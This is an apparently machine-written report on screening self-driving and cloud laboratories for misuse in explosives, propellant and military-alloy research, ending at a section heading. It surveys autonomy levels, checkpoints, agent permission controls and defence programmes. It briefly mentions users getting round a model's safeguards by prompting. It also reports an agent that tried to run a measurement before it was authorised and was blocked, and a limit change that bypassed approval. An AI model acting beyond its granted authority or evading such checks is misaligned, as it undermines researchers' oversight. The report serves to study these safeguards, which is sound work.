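# Dual-use screening of self-driving laboratories for explosives, propellants and weapons-relevant alloys

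## What is a self-driving laboratory, and what would it mean to screen one?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, automated equipment carries them out, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use these laboratories mostly for optimisation, such as finding the adhesive that bonds best or the right processing temperature for a thin film. In newer laboratories, a laboratory agent makes some of the choices. This is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that plans experiments and calls instruments as software tools.

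These laboratories are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A method that finds a good mixture for a battery can also look for one for a propellant. Screening means checking a customer, request, design, material order or experimental plan for misuse before it goes ahead. Companies that make DNA to order already do something like this under self-regulation. There appears to be no published equivalent for explosives, propellants and military alloys in self-driving laboratories. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes screening at the boundary between digital design and physical execution as "largely voluntary" and makes such screening a first-year milestone.

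### The experimental cycle

Researchers usually describe the work as a loop of four steps: design, make, test and analyse. For example, *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) describes how a robot called Clio was used to search for a better battery electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes.

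To set up the problem, people chose electrical conductivity as the target because it is closely tied to fast charging. They picked one salt and three solvents that battery researchers already knew well, and fixed the ranges of proportions to explore. Dividing each range into ten or twelve steps gave more than 1,000 candidate mixtures.

A planning program handled the design. It fitted a statistical model to the measurements so far, which gave every untried mixture x a predicted conductivity μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One of its several rules for choosing the next mixture was to pick the x with the highest μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ is a positive number that sets how much uncertainty counts. A large κ moves the search toward mixtures unlike those already measured, and a small one keeps it close to the best mixture found so far. The researchers also included occasional random picks to stop the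 search from settling too early.

Machines made and tested the mixtures. Pumps and valves dosed each one from ready-made solutions, instruments measured its conductivity, density, viscosity and light absorption, and the system rinsed itself before the next sample. The planner used the conductivity figure to update its model and choose the next mixture. Clio ran 42 experiments in two working days, while the researchers estimated that testing every candidate would take 60 days. People then took over again, selecting six of the new mixtures partly on judgement, and a researcher injected them by hand into small test cells.

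The planner in this loop receives only a few proportions and one score, and it returns a few proportions. The score is the objective function, the number an automated search tries to raise or lower, and its mathematics is not specific to batteries. Clio also accepts instructions from any planning program that can send them in a standard format. An inspector who looked only at the algorithm would therefore learn almost nothing about the purpose of the work, and would learn far more from the ingredients, the choice of score and the people who chose them.

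People also stay involved once the loop is running. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a jammed rack or spilled sample halts the robots at night at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed and checks the cameras. The staff still set the direction of the research and decide what to test next.

### Levels of autonomy

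Self-driving laboratories vary considerably in how autonomous they are. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, use a five-level scale that earlier researchers adapted from the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | What the system does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Helps with single laboratory tasks | Robots that dispense liquids |
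| 2 | Partial autonomy | Takes on some intellectual work, such as writing a protocol | Workflow-planning software |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Runs the whole cycle and needs people only when something unusual happens | A mobile robot chemist |
| 4 | High autonomy | Writes protocols, runs them and revises its hypotheses in light of the results | Adam and Eve, two "robot scientists" in biology |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Pursues a broad research goal that a person sets | None yet |

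Level 3 is the minimum for a self-driving laboratory, and most existing ones sit there. Clio probably belongs there too.

Tobias and Wahab also describe a second scheme, which scores hardware and software separately. The software score depends on whether people or software define the search space (the full set of options under consideration) and select individual experiments from it. This scheme is more useful for screening. With Clio, people defined the search space and the computer only chose experiments within it, so a reviewer could in principle have examined the whole space once, before the experiments began. When the software also defines the space, a review at the start covers much less of what may follow.

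No laboratory has fully reached that stage. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, who prefer a three-level scale of tool, analyst and scientist, place most working self-driving laboratories at the lower levels. As of July 2026, they knew of no verified case in which an agent had made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment entirely on its own.

### Cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely for a fee. They send instructions as code, which robots carry out, and technicians do the steps that are too difficult to automate or not worth the expense. A cloud laboratory need not be self-driving, since a person may write every command, and a self-driving laboratory at a university may have no outside customers. A subscriber can make a cloud laboratory self-driving by letting an AI system write the commands. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University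 built Coscientist, an AI agent that writes code ready to run at Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the largest commercial providers.

The accessibility of these laboratories is easy to overstate. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) gave the average price of an experiment at Emerald as $25. Six years later, Tobias and Wahab put subscriptions at around $50,000 a month and up, which is far less than the roughly $800,000 it may cost to equip a laboratory but still a lot for one person. They add that Strateos, another well-known provider, has stopped selling public subscriptions. The number of providers is also disputed, for example in a forum post titled *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*. Distance is the more lasting concern, because someone can design an experiment in one country and have robots run it in another, under different laws and with nobody present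 who knows what the work is for.

### Energetic materials and weapons-relevant alloys

Energetic materials release stored chemical energy quickly. They include explosives, propellants and pyrotechnics, and have widespread civilian uses. Mines and quarries use explosives to break rock, and rockets use propellants to carry satellites and crews into space. In a car crash, one small pyrotechnic charge may tighten the seat belt while another inflates the airbag.

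Weapons-relevant alloys are metals whose properties give them a controlled military, missile or nuclear use, meaning that governments require a licence for certain transfers. They often have civilian uses too. In aviation, for example, jet engines need alloys that stay strong at very high temperatures, and airframes and landing gear need metals that are both strong and light. Missile and nuclear engineers want many of the same properties.

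Energetic materials and weapons-relevant alloys raise different concerns. A small amount of an energetic material can injure someone nearby, so the hazard is present in the laboratory itself. An alloy sample usually poses no such hazard. Its sensitivity depends on how well it performs, how it was processed and where it will be used, and only the first two may be observable in the laboratory. In both classes, a legitimate project and a harmful one can look alike for a long time, because safer airbag charges and better turbine blades are things a materials laboratory should be working on.

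### Safety and security

Safety is protection from accidents, and security is protection from deliberate harm. Tobias and Wahab distinguish the two by intention. In their example, a cloud laboratory mislabels or misloads a material and produces a noxious gas, which is a safety failure if a coding error caused it and a security incident if a saboteur did.

The distinction matters because a measure that improves safety may do nothing for security. A blast shield, for example, protects the technician but does not restrict who gets the data. Tobias and Wahab point out that self-driving laboratories typically handle small quantities, which limits the damage from a fire or explosion. Small quantities help security much less, since the valuable product of a materials search is often the measurement, and a small sample may be enough to get one. The gap is wider still for alloys, because a laboratory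 could have a spotless safety record while doing alloy research that its government would never have licensed for that customer.

### Six points where a check could sit

Suppose a small company wants to repeat the electrolyte search at a cloud laboratory. A person or a program could check its project at six points.

Screening begins with checking who the customer is, whom they work for and why they want the work done. The battery company would show its registration and explain its product. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025), a network of European research institutes, warned that cloud laboratories risk becoming targets of illicit procurement and that their awareness of the danger "varies significantly". Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note proposals for bank-style customer checks and for a cloud laboratory security consortium modelled on the gene-synthesis industry's.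 A university's own laboratory has no customer in this sense, so the employer would be responsible for the checks.

The next thing to screen is the request. The company asks for the highest conductivity obtainable from four named ingredients, and a reviewer can judge whether that goal and those ingredients fit the stated purpose, provided the laboratory provider sees the request. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article observed that a conventional contract laboratory has to be told what experiment the client wants, whereas a cloud laboratory does not necessarily know what its subscribers are running. This may have changed since 2019. Tobias and Wahab quote Coscientist's developers, who credited the major cloud laboratories with having their own screening and monitoring systems.

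The proposed design is the mixture that the planner selects to test. Here there would be about 40 of them, all inside a space that people had already approved, so checking each one separately would add little. Separate checks would be more useful if an agent could suggest new ingredients, because each suggestion could fall outside the approved space. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety architecture for these laboratories, puts a content filter at the planning stage.

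Ordering materials involves an outside party, the supplier. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends screening by material providers and limits on purchases that an AI system makes by itself. A laboratory can also restrict what its machines may handle. *Safe-SDL* includes lists of approved materials that are enforced at the moment of execution, so they still apply if someone has used prompts to get around the model's own safeguards. Such a list would be short and easy to write for the electrolyte search, but broader materials research would need a long one that included many precursors (chemicals from which other substances are made) and metal powders with everyday industrial uses. Approving each item separately would therefore reveal little about the risk of combining them.

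Screening can also cover the experimental plan, which is the sequence of pumping, heating and measuring. A pre-execution check is a test that a plan must pass before equipment may carry it out, and Clio, now at the University of Michigan, offers a working example. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced Clio's device-specific scripts with short files that state which instruments an experiment needs, what each should do and in what order. In their design, software checks the file for impossible settings and missing steps before the run, then checks the live state of the equipment during it. A heating command goes through only if the heater is free, calibrated and within its safe range. Yang and colleagues want such rules to guard against "misaligned, erroneous, or malicious scientists", and a plan that a program can read is easier to screen than the scripts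 it replaced. But the conditions they describe mostly concern the equipment, so they are more likely to stop an unsafe temperature than an experiment with a dangerous purpose.

The last stage to screen is the results, after the first experiment but before the next cycle begins or the data are released. For the battery company, this would mean a glance at a table of conductivities. In a sensitive field, a reviewer might notice that a campaign had drifted from its stated aim, or hold back part of the output. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls for logging, auditing and "proportionate controls" on the release of exceptionally dangerous procedures. It also argues that oversight should depend on the risk of the work and not merely on its field or vocabulary, which seems right for materials whose names are in everyday use in mining and aviation.

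### What a model can propose and what it may do

All six checks depend on distinguishing a model's capability, which is what it can work out or propose, from its authority, which is what the surrounding system allows it to carry out. A very knowledgeable model with no access to instruments can produce only text, while a weaker one with full control of a well-stocked laboratory can produce samples.

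Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built this separation into a chemistry laboratory in Toronto. Their agent chose which samples to measure and interpreted the results, but it could not control the instrument directly. A researcher first approved the limits of the campaign, including the method, the permitted samples and the number of measurements, and separately switched on the agent's execution rights. Every request then went through software checks that the agent could not alter. The checks refused or deferred 12 of 465 tool calls. They refused one because the agent tried to submit a measurement before the researcher had switched on its execution rights. Most of the others had routine causes, such as a duplicate request or a busy instrument.

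This is decent evidence that a laboratory can hold an agent to its permissions in ordinary use, but not that it would detect a harmful experiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their checks as "operational rather than chemical". The agent also did no synthesis, since people had prepared all the samples. Limits on an agent's authority also depend on the procedure for changing them. When the researcher wanted more measurements than the approved limit allowed, the interface had no way to amend it, so the new figure went straight into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step.

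Researchers also disagree about how often a person should have to approve the work. Tobias and Wahab want accountable people to review and approve all experimental plans and code, with no changes possible afterwards. Liu and colleagues ask for one approval per campaign, and at one point their agent worked for nearly eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. Approving every step would sacrifice much of the speed that makes these laboratories attractive. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest that an agent's autonomy should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of the action. By that standard, a single approval is plenty for four familiar electrolyte ingredients, but it would be hard to defend for an open-ended search among energetic materials, where a small change of ingredient can turn one kind of project into another.

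## What can autonomous materials laboratories do today?

Autonomous laboratories can make and measure small samples for weeks at a time if people choose the field, stock the ingredients and stand by to fix problems. How much this matters for misuse depends on which of three stages a system has reached. Proposing a material means producing a composition or structure that looks promising on a computer. Making a sample means turning that proposal into a powder, film or liquid and confirming by measurement that it is the intended material. Producing a useful quantity means making enough of it, consistently enough, to put in a product. Researchers and companies often call either of the first two a "discovery", so published claims need careful reading.

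### The systems of 2023

Coscientist, the Carnegie Mellon agent that writes code for Emerald Cloud Lab, combined OpenAI's GPT-4 language model with internet search and control of laboratory equipment. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, it learned a cloud laboratory's programming language from the documentation and carried out a well-known type of chemical reaction from start to finish. People still moved the sample plates between machines. Coscientist's developers also studied how someone might misuse it.

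ChemCrow, from the same year, relied more heavily on specialist software. Its developers connected a language model to tools written by chemists, so that reliable programs would handle jobs such as looking up molecules and planning syntheses. ChemCrow planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and several catalysts, and a robotic laboratory at IBM made them. The tools were largely open-source, but Tobias and Wahab note that running such a system takes substantial computing resources and expertise.

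Both systems could carry out a physical reaction from a request in plain English. Chemists already knew how to run most of these reactions, so they provided little evidence about whether an AI system could find anything new.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes powders of inorganic compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable. For each target compound, software proposes up to five recipes based on the scientific literature. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, and other software infers from the product's X-ray pattern which crystals have formed. If a recipe fails, the planning software tries to improve it. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

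Other scientists questioned both the novelty of the compounds and the interpretation of the X-ray patterns. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also re-examined the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. That lowers the success rate from 71% to a little over 60%. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

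The robots performed fairly well, since 36 confirmed compounds in 17 days is a lot of synthesis. The weak point was the software used to identify what they had made. This matters for screening because neither a person trying to make a dangerous material nor a reviewer checking what the laboratory had made could simply trust its report of the results.

### A battery search run by agents

The Berkeley group has since built a version of the A-Lab for materials that air would ruin, with the robots sealed inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to search for lithium halide spinels, a family of crystals that conduct lithium ions and might serve as solid electrolytes in batteries.

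Language-model agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5, proposed most of the experiments. One agent looked for odd results, guessed at the cause and designed an experiment to test the guess. Another looked for trends across all the samples and applied them to untried combinations. After the 289th sample, a modified version of the trend-finding agent replaced the original. It started from 40 candidates picked by a statistical model, which made the growing dataset easier to handle.

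The campaign lasted 53 days at the end of 2025 and produced 352 samples. The agents proposed 263 of them, and researchers designed the other 89, including the 77 that gave the agents their first data. Together, the samples contained 19 metals and covered 124 of the 171 possible pairs, a broad search by the standards of a human research group.

The evidence that the agents got better at the search is weak. Fei and colleagues counted a sample as a success if it conducted well enough and consisted mostly of the intended type of crystal. The success rate rose fourfold, from 1.33% in the agents' first 75 samples to 5.33% in their last 75, but that is an increase from one success to four. If the agents had learned nothing, five successes would still split at least that unevenly between two equal groups more than a third of the time. None of the 77 starting samples succeeded, but the comparison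 is unfair because the researchers made those partly to test the equipment.

Individual episodes are more convincing. One of the starting samples had conducted poorly, and an agent suggested that its ingredients had not fully reacted. The agent then raised the furnace temperature in steps and got about three times the conductivity from a closely related composition. In another case, the agents repeatedly tried and failed to remove an unwanted second type of crystal from a good conductor. Fei and colleagues suspect that this crystal caused the high conductivity.

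People chose the family of materials and wrote the agents' instructions. They also sealed each sample by hand before its X-ray measurement, and the conductivity tests were only partly automated. Each heating cycle took an average of 21 hours, so the furnaces limited the laboratory's output, and a faster model would not have increased it much. With two furnaces holding up to six samples each, the laboratory averaged between six and seven samples a day.

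Fei and colleagues also examined the reasons the agents gave for their proposals. About a fifth of the individual claims relied on earlier scientific literature, and that share fell as the campaign's own data accumulated. This suggests a limit to safeguards that only restrict what a model knows, because an agent with a laboratory can also learn from new measurements.

### Choosing what to measure

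Liu and colleagues' Toronto agent had a narrower task and could request measurements but not control the instrument directly. It proposed a set of conditions for a known reaction that makes an organic dye. Chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared 28 small samples on one plate. The agent then chose the order of measurement, interpreted the results and looked for the conditions that produced the most dye.

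The agent performed competently. The instrument gave usable data for 26 of the 28 samples, and the agent flagged the other two as probable failed transfers. Its ranking of the conditions matched a separate analysis, and three organic chemists agreed with its identification of the product. But the researcher had told the agent to measure every sample, so the campaign did not test whether it could choose well between them.

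To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the instrument with a simulator that held the stored results and released each one only when the agent requested it. They ran 23 campaigns with limits of 1 to 28 measurements. With one or two measurements, the agent never identified the best sample. With four, it succeeded in two of three runs, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It typically reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement, whereas measuring in random order would take (28 + 1)/2 = 14.5 on average. At 15 minutes per measurement, this saves nearly two hours.

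Random order is a weak baseline, however. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with a standard statistical planner like the one that ran the electrolyte search, and they tested only one model, Claude Opus 5, on one plate. The agent also behaved differently when it was allowed many measurements. In the single run with a limit of 28, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best sample only on the 21st measurement. The results show that an agent can take over some of an analytical chemist's routine decisions, but not that it can explore unfamiliar chemistry.

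### Laboratories that set themselves up

Most self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures that their builders prepared. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues called this rigidity a serious limit on open-ended discovery and said that hardware had advanced more slowly than software. A few months later, *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) described a system in Toronto that adds some of the missing procedures itself.

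The system uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Given a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and details of the equipment, it builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the room and its machines. It then works out which controls and robot movements the experiment needs, practises them in simulation and refines them on the real robot using cameras and force sensors. Once a movement works reliably, the system saves it as an ordinary program that can run without the language model.

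In the main test, the system prepared a 96-well plate of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. It wrote a program of 236 commands for a pipetting robot, tried it in a simulator and locked the file against later changes. A robot arm then took the plate through 19 stages, including sealing it and loading it into an instrument that kept it warm and measured its light for eight hours. In the brightest well, the glow intensified until the end, as expected if quantum dots were growing.

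People still requested the chemistry, approved the plan before it ran, made the stock solutions and pipetted them into the plate from which the robot drew. During development, they also had to step in when agents disagreed and got stuck in loops. The experiment had no second round based on the results of the first, so it was not a search for a better material.

The chemistry is modest, but the engineering is more impressive. The system designed a missing vial holder, 3D-printed it and had a robot install it. It also learned to load samples into an instrument whose drawer was built for manual use. Its more ambitious plans, such as using robots to carry samples between floors, have only been simulated.

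A reviewer screening a laboratory can currently learn a lot about what it might do from its equipment and the procedures its staff have set up. These would be a less reliable guide if the laboratory could add procedures by itself, and an approval could quickly go out of date.

### Has any system made a discovery on its own?

In their July 2026 roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argued that no agent had yet made and confirmed a discovery on its own, because each of the best-funded systems lacked something different. Those that reasoned most independently relied on people to do the experiments. The A-Lab did the most synthesis without help, but its claims of novelty were contested. Systems that completed the whole cycle alone did so only on computers. In one celebrated case, the AI system worked out a mechanism that a human laboratory had already established but not yet published.

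Two projects in drug chemistry come closer. Both involve Molecule.one, a company in Warsaw and San Francisco whose automated laboratory, Maria, tests reactions in microlitre volumes. The first project was with OpenAI. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that GPT-5.4 and Maria chose the research area, generated and rated proposals, and ran the experiments. In June 2026, OpenAI announced the result, an improvement to a difficult reaction used in making medicines.

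In the second project, with Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 and Maria took 31 days to conceive and validate a new process for making drug-like molecules. According to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ спланировал 384 химических эксперимента за 30 минут* ("AI planned 384 chemical experiments in 30 minutes"), work began on October 2, the AI systems proposed the reaction three days later, and by October 12 they had a plan for 384 experiments. Chemists then checked the plan and corrected it where necessary. The first experiments did not give the expected result.

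On a strict reading, the roadmap's judgement still holds, because people reviewed the plan and the developers describe both projects as "near-autonomous". But the gap to full autonomy is much smaller than in the roadmap's examples of validated discoveries, where people carried out all the physical experiments. The strict reading also matters less for misuse, because a system that needs a chemist to correct its plans may still do most of the chemist's work. The correction step does have some security value, because it guarantees that a qualified person reads the plan. Nobody appears to have published an equally autonomous discovery of a new material.

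### From a proposal to a useful quantity

AI systems are most advanced at proposing materials. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026), for example, describes a team of agents that runs complex materials simulations from start to finish. This lets many more researchers use a specialist method, but the method only produces predictions.

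In a benchmark from the company Discovered Materials, language models found far more materials that were stable on a computer than materials a chemist could plausibly make. *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether language models can find new insulating materials that could carry heat out of computer chips. All seven models tested found candidates that passed the computational checks, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run. However, only one of its candidates had a plausible synthesis route, and none of the other six models' candidates did. The company was still trying to make the materials in its laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what is possible now.

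Making a small sample is the step that self-driving laboratories have improved most. They do it best when the samples are alike and suit the equipment, as with a plate of liquids or a rack of powders that all go through the same furnace. Confirming what the sample is can be harder than making it, as was the case at the A-Lab. Similarly, the agents used by Fei and colleagues often attributed differences in conductivity to the arrangement of atoms in the crystal, but the laboratory had no instrument that could check this.

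None of these projects attempted to produce a useful quantity. The dye reactions in Toronto each had a volume of 0.2 millilitres. Larger batches generally need different equipment, more raw material and engineers who can keep the product uniform. A planner that has learned from small samples has no data on any of this. Anyone trying to produce larger batches would also have to buy materials in bulk, which gives suppliers and governments another chance to notice.

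Limits on production capacity make large-scale manufacture by an amateur less of a concern. They offer much less protection against a state or an established manufacturer, which could take over production using data from a small sample.

### Costs and access

The price of a self-driving laboratory varies widely with what it has to do. Tobias and Wahab put specialised commercial systems for handling and analysing chemicals at more than $1 million. General-purpose robots start at around $10,000, and enthusiasts can assemble a simple liquid-handling machine from open designs for a few hundred dollars. The cheap machines take much more time and skill, because their owners have to build them, write software and get instruments from different manufacturers to work together.

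Renting avoids most of that work but is expensive over time. At the prices Tobias and Wahab give, a cloud laboratory subscription costs about $600,000 a year, while a laboratory costs $800,000 to equip and $80,000 a year to maintain. Buying therefore becomes cheaper after about a year and a half, not counting staff and premises. But a subscriber who uses the full capacity may get far more for the money. Emerald Cloud Lab claims that its customers can process 46,620 samples a year, compared with 8,880 in a traditional laboratory.

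Lack of skill may be a bigger barrier than lack of money, and AI is reducing the skill required. Tobias and Wahab expected cloud laboratories to offer their own AI agents eventually, so that customers could describe an experiment in plain language instead of code. AI may also help people who own their equipment. The Toronto system developed by Bai and colleagues built a digital twin and a model of 28 fluid channels for an existing chemistry platform in about 90 minutes, although experts supervised the experiments that followed.

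Access is likely to widen first for work with liquids at moderate temperatures, because the robots for it are cheap and common. Many materials need furnaces, powder handling or an air-free enclosure such as the Berkeley glovebox, which was a custom installation at a national laboratory. Customer screening at cloud laboratories would cover only the people who rent access to them.

### Public programmes and private companies

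The main public effort in the United States is the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to federal science that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order put the Department of Energy in charge and asked for a review of federal facilities that could support robotic laboratories and AI-directed experiments. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, whose roadmap the department sponsored, say the mission has put such laboratories at the centre of federal science strategy. They also describe a federal test bed that would link programmable cloud laboratories through shared networks and data standards.

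Much of this was still at the planning stage in July 2026. The roadmap's scorecard listed a national framework for scientific instruments as open (not yet achieved), although the Genesis Mission had provided part of the structure. Agents that work across institutions also need a way to prove who they are and whom they act for, and the roadmap scheduled common rules on this for its second year. If the laboratories are connected before those rules exist, it will be harder to tell which institution is responsible for checking an experiment.

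Private companies are moving faster. Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars to build what it calls "AI science factories", and Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first funding round for closed-loop materials discovery. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues complained that several of the best-funded companies had published little peer-reviewed evidence of what their systems could do. Some companies may be exaggerating, but others may be withholding good results from competitors, in which case autonomous laboratories can already do more with materials than the published record shows.

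## How far has AI entered research on explosives, propellants and military alloys?

Several American defence laboratories use AI to predict how explosives and propellants will behave, and some use it to propose new ones. There is much less public evidence that anyone has made and tested the proposed materials, and there appears to be no public report of a self-driving laboratory that designs, makes and tests energetic materials by itself. Alloy research has gone further. Robots make or test structural metals at a few defence-funded laboratories, and at least one company has a self-driving laboratory for alloys.

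This record is incomplete. Nearly all the publicly known programmes are American, most have military funding, and secrecy and export rules limit what they can publish. The lack of a published result is therefore weaker evidence that the work has not been done than it would be in battery research.

### Predicting how energetic materials behave

AI's role is best documented at the prediction stage. The journal article *Machine Learning Models for High Explosive Crystal Density and Performance* explains that its researchers turned to machine learning because the discovery of better explosives "has largely stalled". They assembled a database of 21,000 molecules that chemists had already made, to train models that could screen new molecules before anyone tried to make them.

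A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, described a similar approach in a presentation to the American Physical Society. In *Discovery of Novel Energetic Materials via High-Throughput Computations and Machine Learning*, a purely computational study, Ullberg, Davis and colleagues use physics calculations to train a surrogate, a statistical model that approximates those calculations much faster. The calculations are too slow to cover every possible molecule, so the group uses the surrogate to screen vast numbers of molecules for performance and stability. It uses other models to identify the features that help a molecule withstand heat.

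Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), another weapons laboratory, has worked with Carnegie Mellon University to predict how molecules pack in a crystal. According to LLNL's *The Laboratory in the News*, such predictions could reduce the need for trial-and-error synthesis. The study examined energetic materials already in common use, so it does not show whether the predictions would help discover new ones. A model that does well on familiar compounds may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

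### Candidates generated by computer

The clearest public example of AI proposing new energetic materials is the Energetics Technology Center's (ETC) work with the Office of Naval Research. ETC's *Machine-Assisted Discovery & Invention* describes prediction models, a generative system that identifies new candidates, and software that extracts information from technical literature. ETC also developed a way to estimate how changing a formulation would affect a full-scale product. It delivered the tools to the Navy's energetics centre at Indian Head, Maryland, and shared capabilities with Army and Department of Energy laboratories.

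ETC does not mention synthesizing or testing any candidate. The Navy has the facilities to do both and could have done so since then. Anthony (2026) reported in *NAVFAC Washington Delivers World-Class Advanced Energetics Research Laboratory Complex* that Indian Head took over a new 21,000-square-foot research building in June 2026, but no public account connects the building with the AI tools.

Generative systems can also design a material's form instead of its chemistry. *Generative AI Speeds 3D Energetic Material Design for Custom Combustion* (Chandrashekar, 2026) describes a system that produces three-dimensional structures that, in simulation, burn the way the user chooses.

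In the Discovered Materials benchmark, hardly any of the models' candidates had a plausible synthesis route. There is no obvious reason to expect better results for explosives, where making a candidate is also dangerous.

### Synthesis and testing of energetic materials

Livermore's Project DarkStar, which ran from 2021 to 2023, is the strongest public case of AI predictions being combined with physical experiments on explosives. Its researchers used inverse design, in which software starts from the desired result and works back to the conditions that would produce it. LLNL's *DarkStar* (2026) reports that the team demonstrated advances in prediction and control in high-explosive experiments and fusion studies. The project concerned how materials deform under extreme forces. The laboratory mentions no new explosive compound, but it credits the project with enabling a new approach to weapons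 design.

Robotic handling has developed separately. The Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing (ARM) Institute, which the US defence department funds, supported a project led by Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and completed in 2023. *Safe Robotic Handling of Energetic Materials* describes the aim as reducing exposure by using robots for a refilling task. The partners included the robot maker FANUC and Schlumberger, an oilfield services company whose industry also uses explosives. The ARM Institute called existing manufacturing "highly manual" despite the risk of fires, injuries and deaths.

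The robot in this project repeated a refilling task and did not choose experiments. But safe handling is one of the capabilities a self-driving laboratory for energetic materials would need, and the defence establishment now has versions of most of the others. It is not publicly known whether anyone has combined them.

AI-designed military hardware can make AI research on military materials look more advanced than it is. In June 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced that it had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to develop a flight test vehicle, which it dropped twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. Flight testing comes much later in development than identifying candidate molecules, but the announcement describes no new material.

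### Alloys are further along

Military interest in autonomous materials research predates today's language-model agents. At a 2022 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Autonomous Materials Discovery and Optimization* (2023), Benji Maruyama of the Air Force Research Laboratory described the lab's Autonomous Research System, which had learned to grow carbon nanotubes on its own, as the first closed-loop research robot for materials. A speaker from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency explained part of the appeal by noting that a new material generally takes a decade to design, so materials scientists have to guess what engineers will want ten years later.

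The Army has since sponsored a search that produced an alloy. Researchers from Texas A&M and two other universities combined machine learning, physics simulations and laboratory experiments to search for high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in substantial proportions. Texas A&M Engineering's *Texas A&M selected for High-Throughput Materials Discovery for Extreme Environments Center* reports that they found a suitable alloy in less than a year, with about 80 experiments instead of roughly 50,000, and that conventional methods would have taken centuries.

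The alloy is good evidence that AI-guided selection can lead to a tested material. The 625-year comparison is less convincing because it assumes testing all 50,000 options at 80 experiments a year, which no competent metallurgist would do. The work also took two dozen students and ten research groups, and fully automated systems were still a goal for the new centre.

Two laboratories at Johns Hopkins University show which parts of the cycle can now be done by robots. The first, AIMD-L, is an Army-sponsored testing laboratory where six robot arms and a conveyor carry metal and ceramic samples between instruments (Hufnagel, Addepalli and colleagues, *AIMD-L*, 2026). One instrument measures the sample's response to a sudden shock, another identifies its crystals, and a third presses a tiny point into its surface to measure hardness. Together they can run thousands of tests a day on hundreds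 of samples. A person or an AI agent can give the instructions through the same software interface.

AIMD-L can test the metal samples it receives, but it cannot yet run a fully automated search. It has no way to reheat or reshape a sample in response to a result, so it cannot change the metal's internal structure.

The second laboratory, TETRA, which belongs to the university's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and also has defence funding, has some of the missing equipment. Johns Hopkins APL's *Accelerating Materials Innovation for Defense* lists 3D printing, a melting furnace, heat treatment, hot forging and robotic strength tests in one facility. TETRA's researchers hope to add an AI "co-investigator" that would design and test materials autonomously, but they do not report having one.

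The most complete cycle of prediction, synthesis and measurement may be at Radical AI, a private company founded in New York in 2024. It uses AI to screen possible compositions and a self-driving laboratory to make samples. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the laboratory can make and characterise more than 25 alloys in a day. Joseph Krause of Radical AI discussed the use of exotic alloys in aerospace and defence in an interview with Latent Space. Making and measuring alloy samples goes well beyond prediction, but much more work is needed to qualify a part for an aircraft.

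The main programmes compare as follows.

| Programme | Stated purpose | Furthest stage made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Alamos screening, Ullberg and colleagues | Explosives that perform well and withstand heat | Prediction |
| Navy discovery tools, ETC | Faster discovery of explosives | Computer-generated candidates |
| DarkStar, LLNL | Control of material deformation, for weapons science | Predictions tested in explosive experiments |
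| Robotic handling, ARM Institute | Less exposure to hazardous materials | Robotics project completed, with no search for new materials |
| Army alloy search, Texas A&M Engineering | Alloys for extreme military conditions | New alloy found with AI and physical experiments |
| AIMD-L, Hufnagel and colleagues | Data on metals and ceramics under extreme conditions | Automated testing |
| TETRA, Johns Hopkins APL | Faster development of defence materials | Rapid production and robotic testing |
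| Radical AI, Rock-Torcivia | Faster materials research | Self-driving laboratory for alloys |

### Why data and physical testing limit the field

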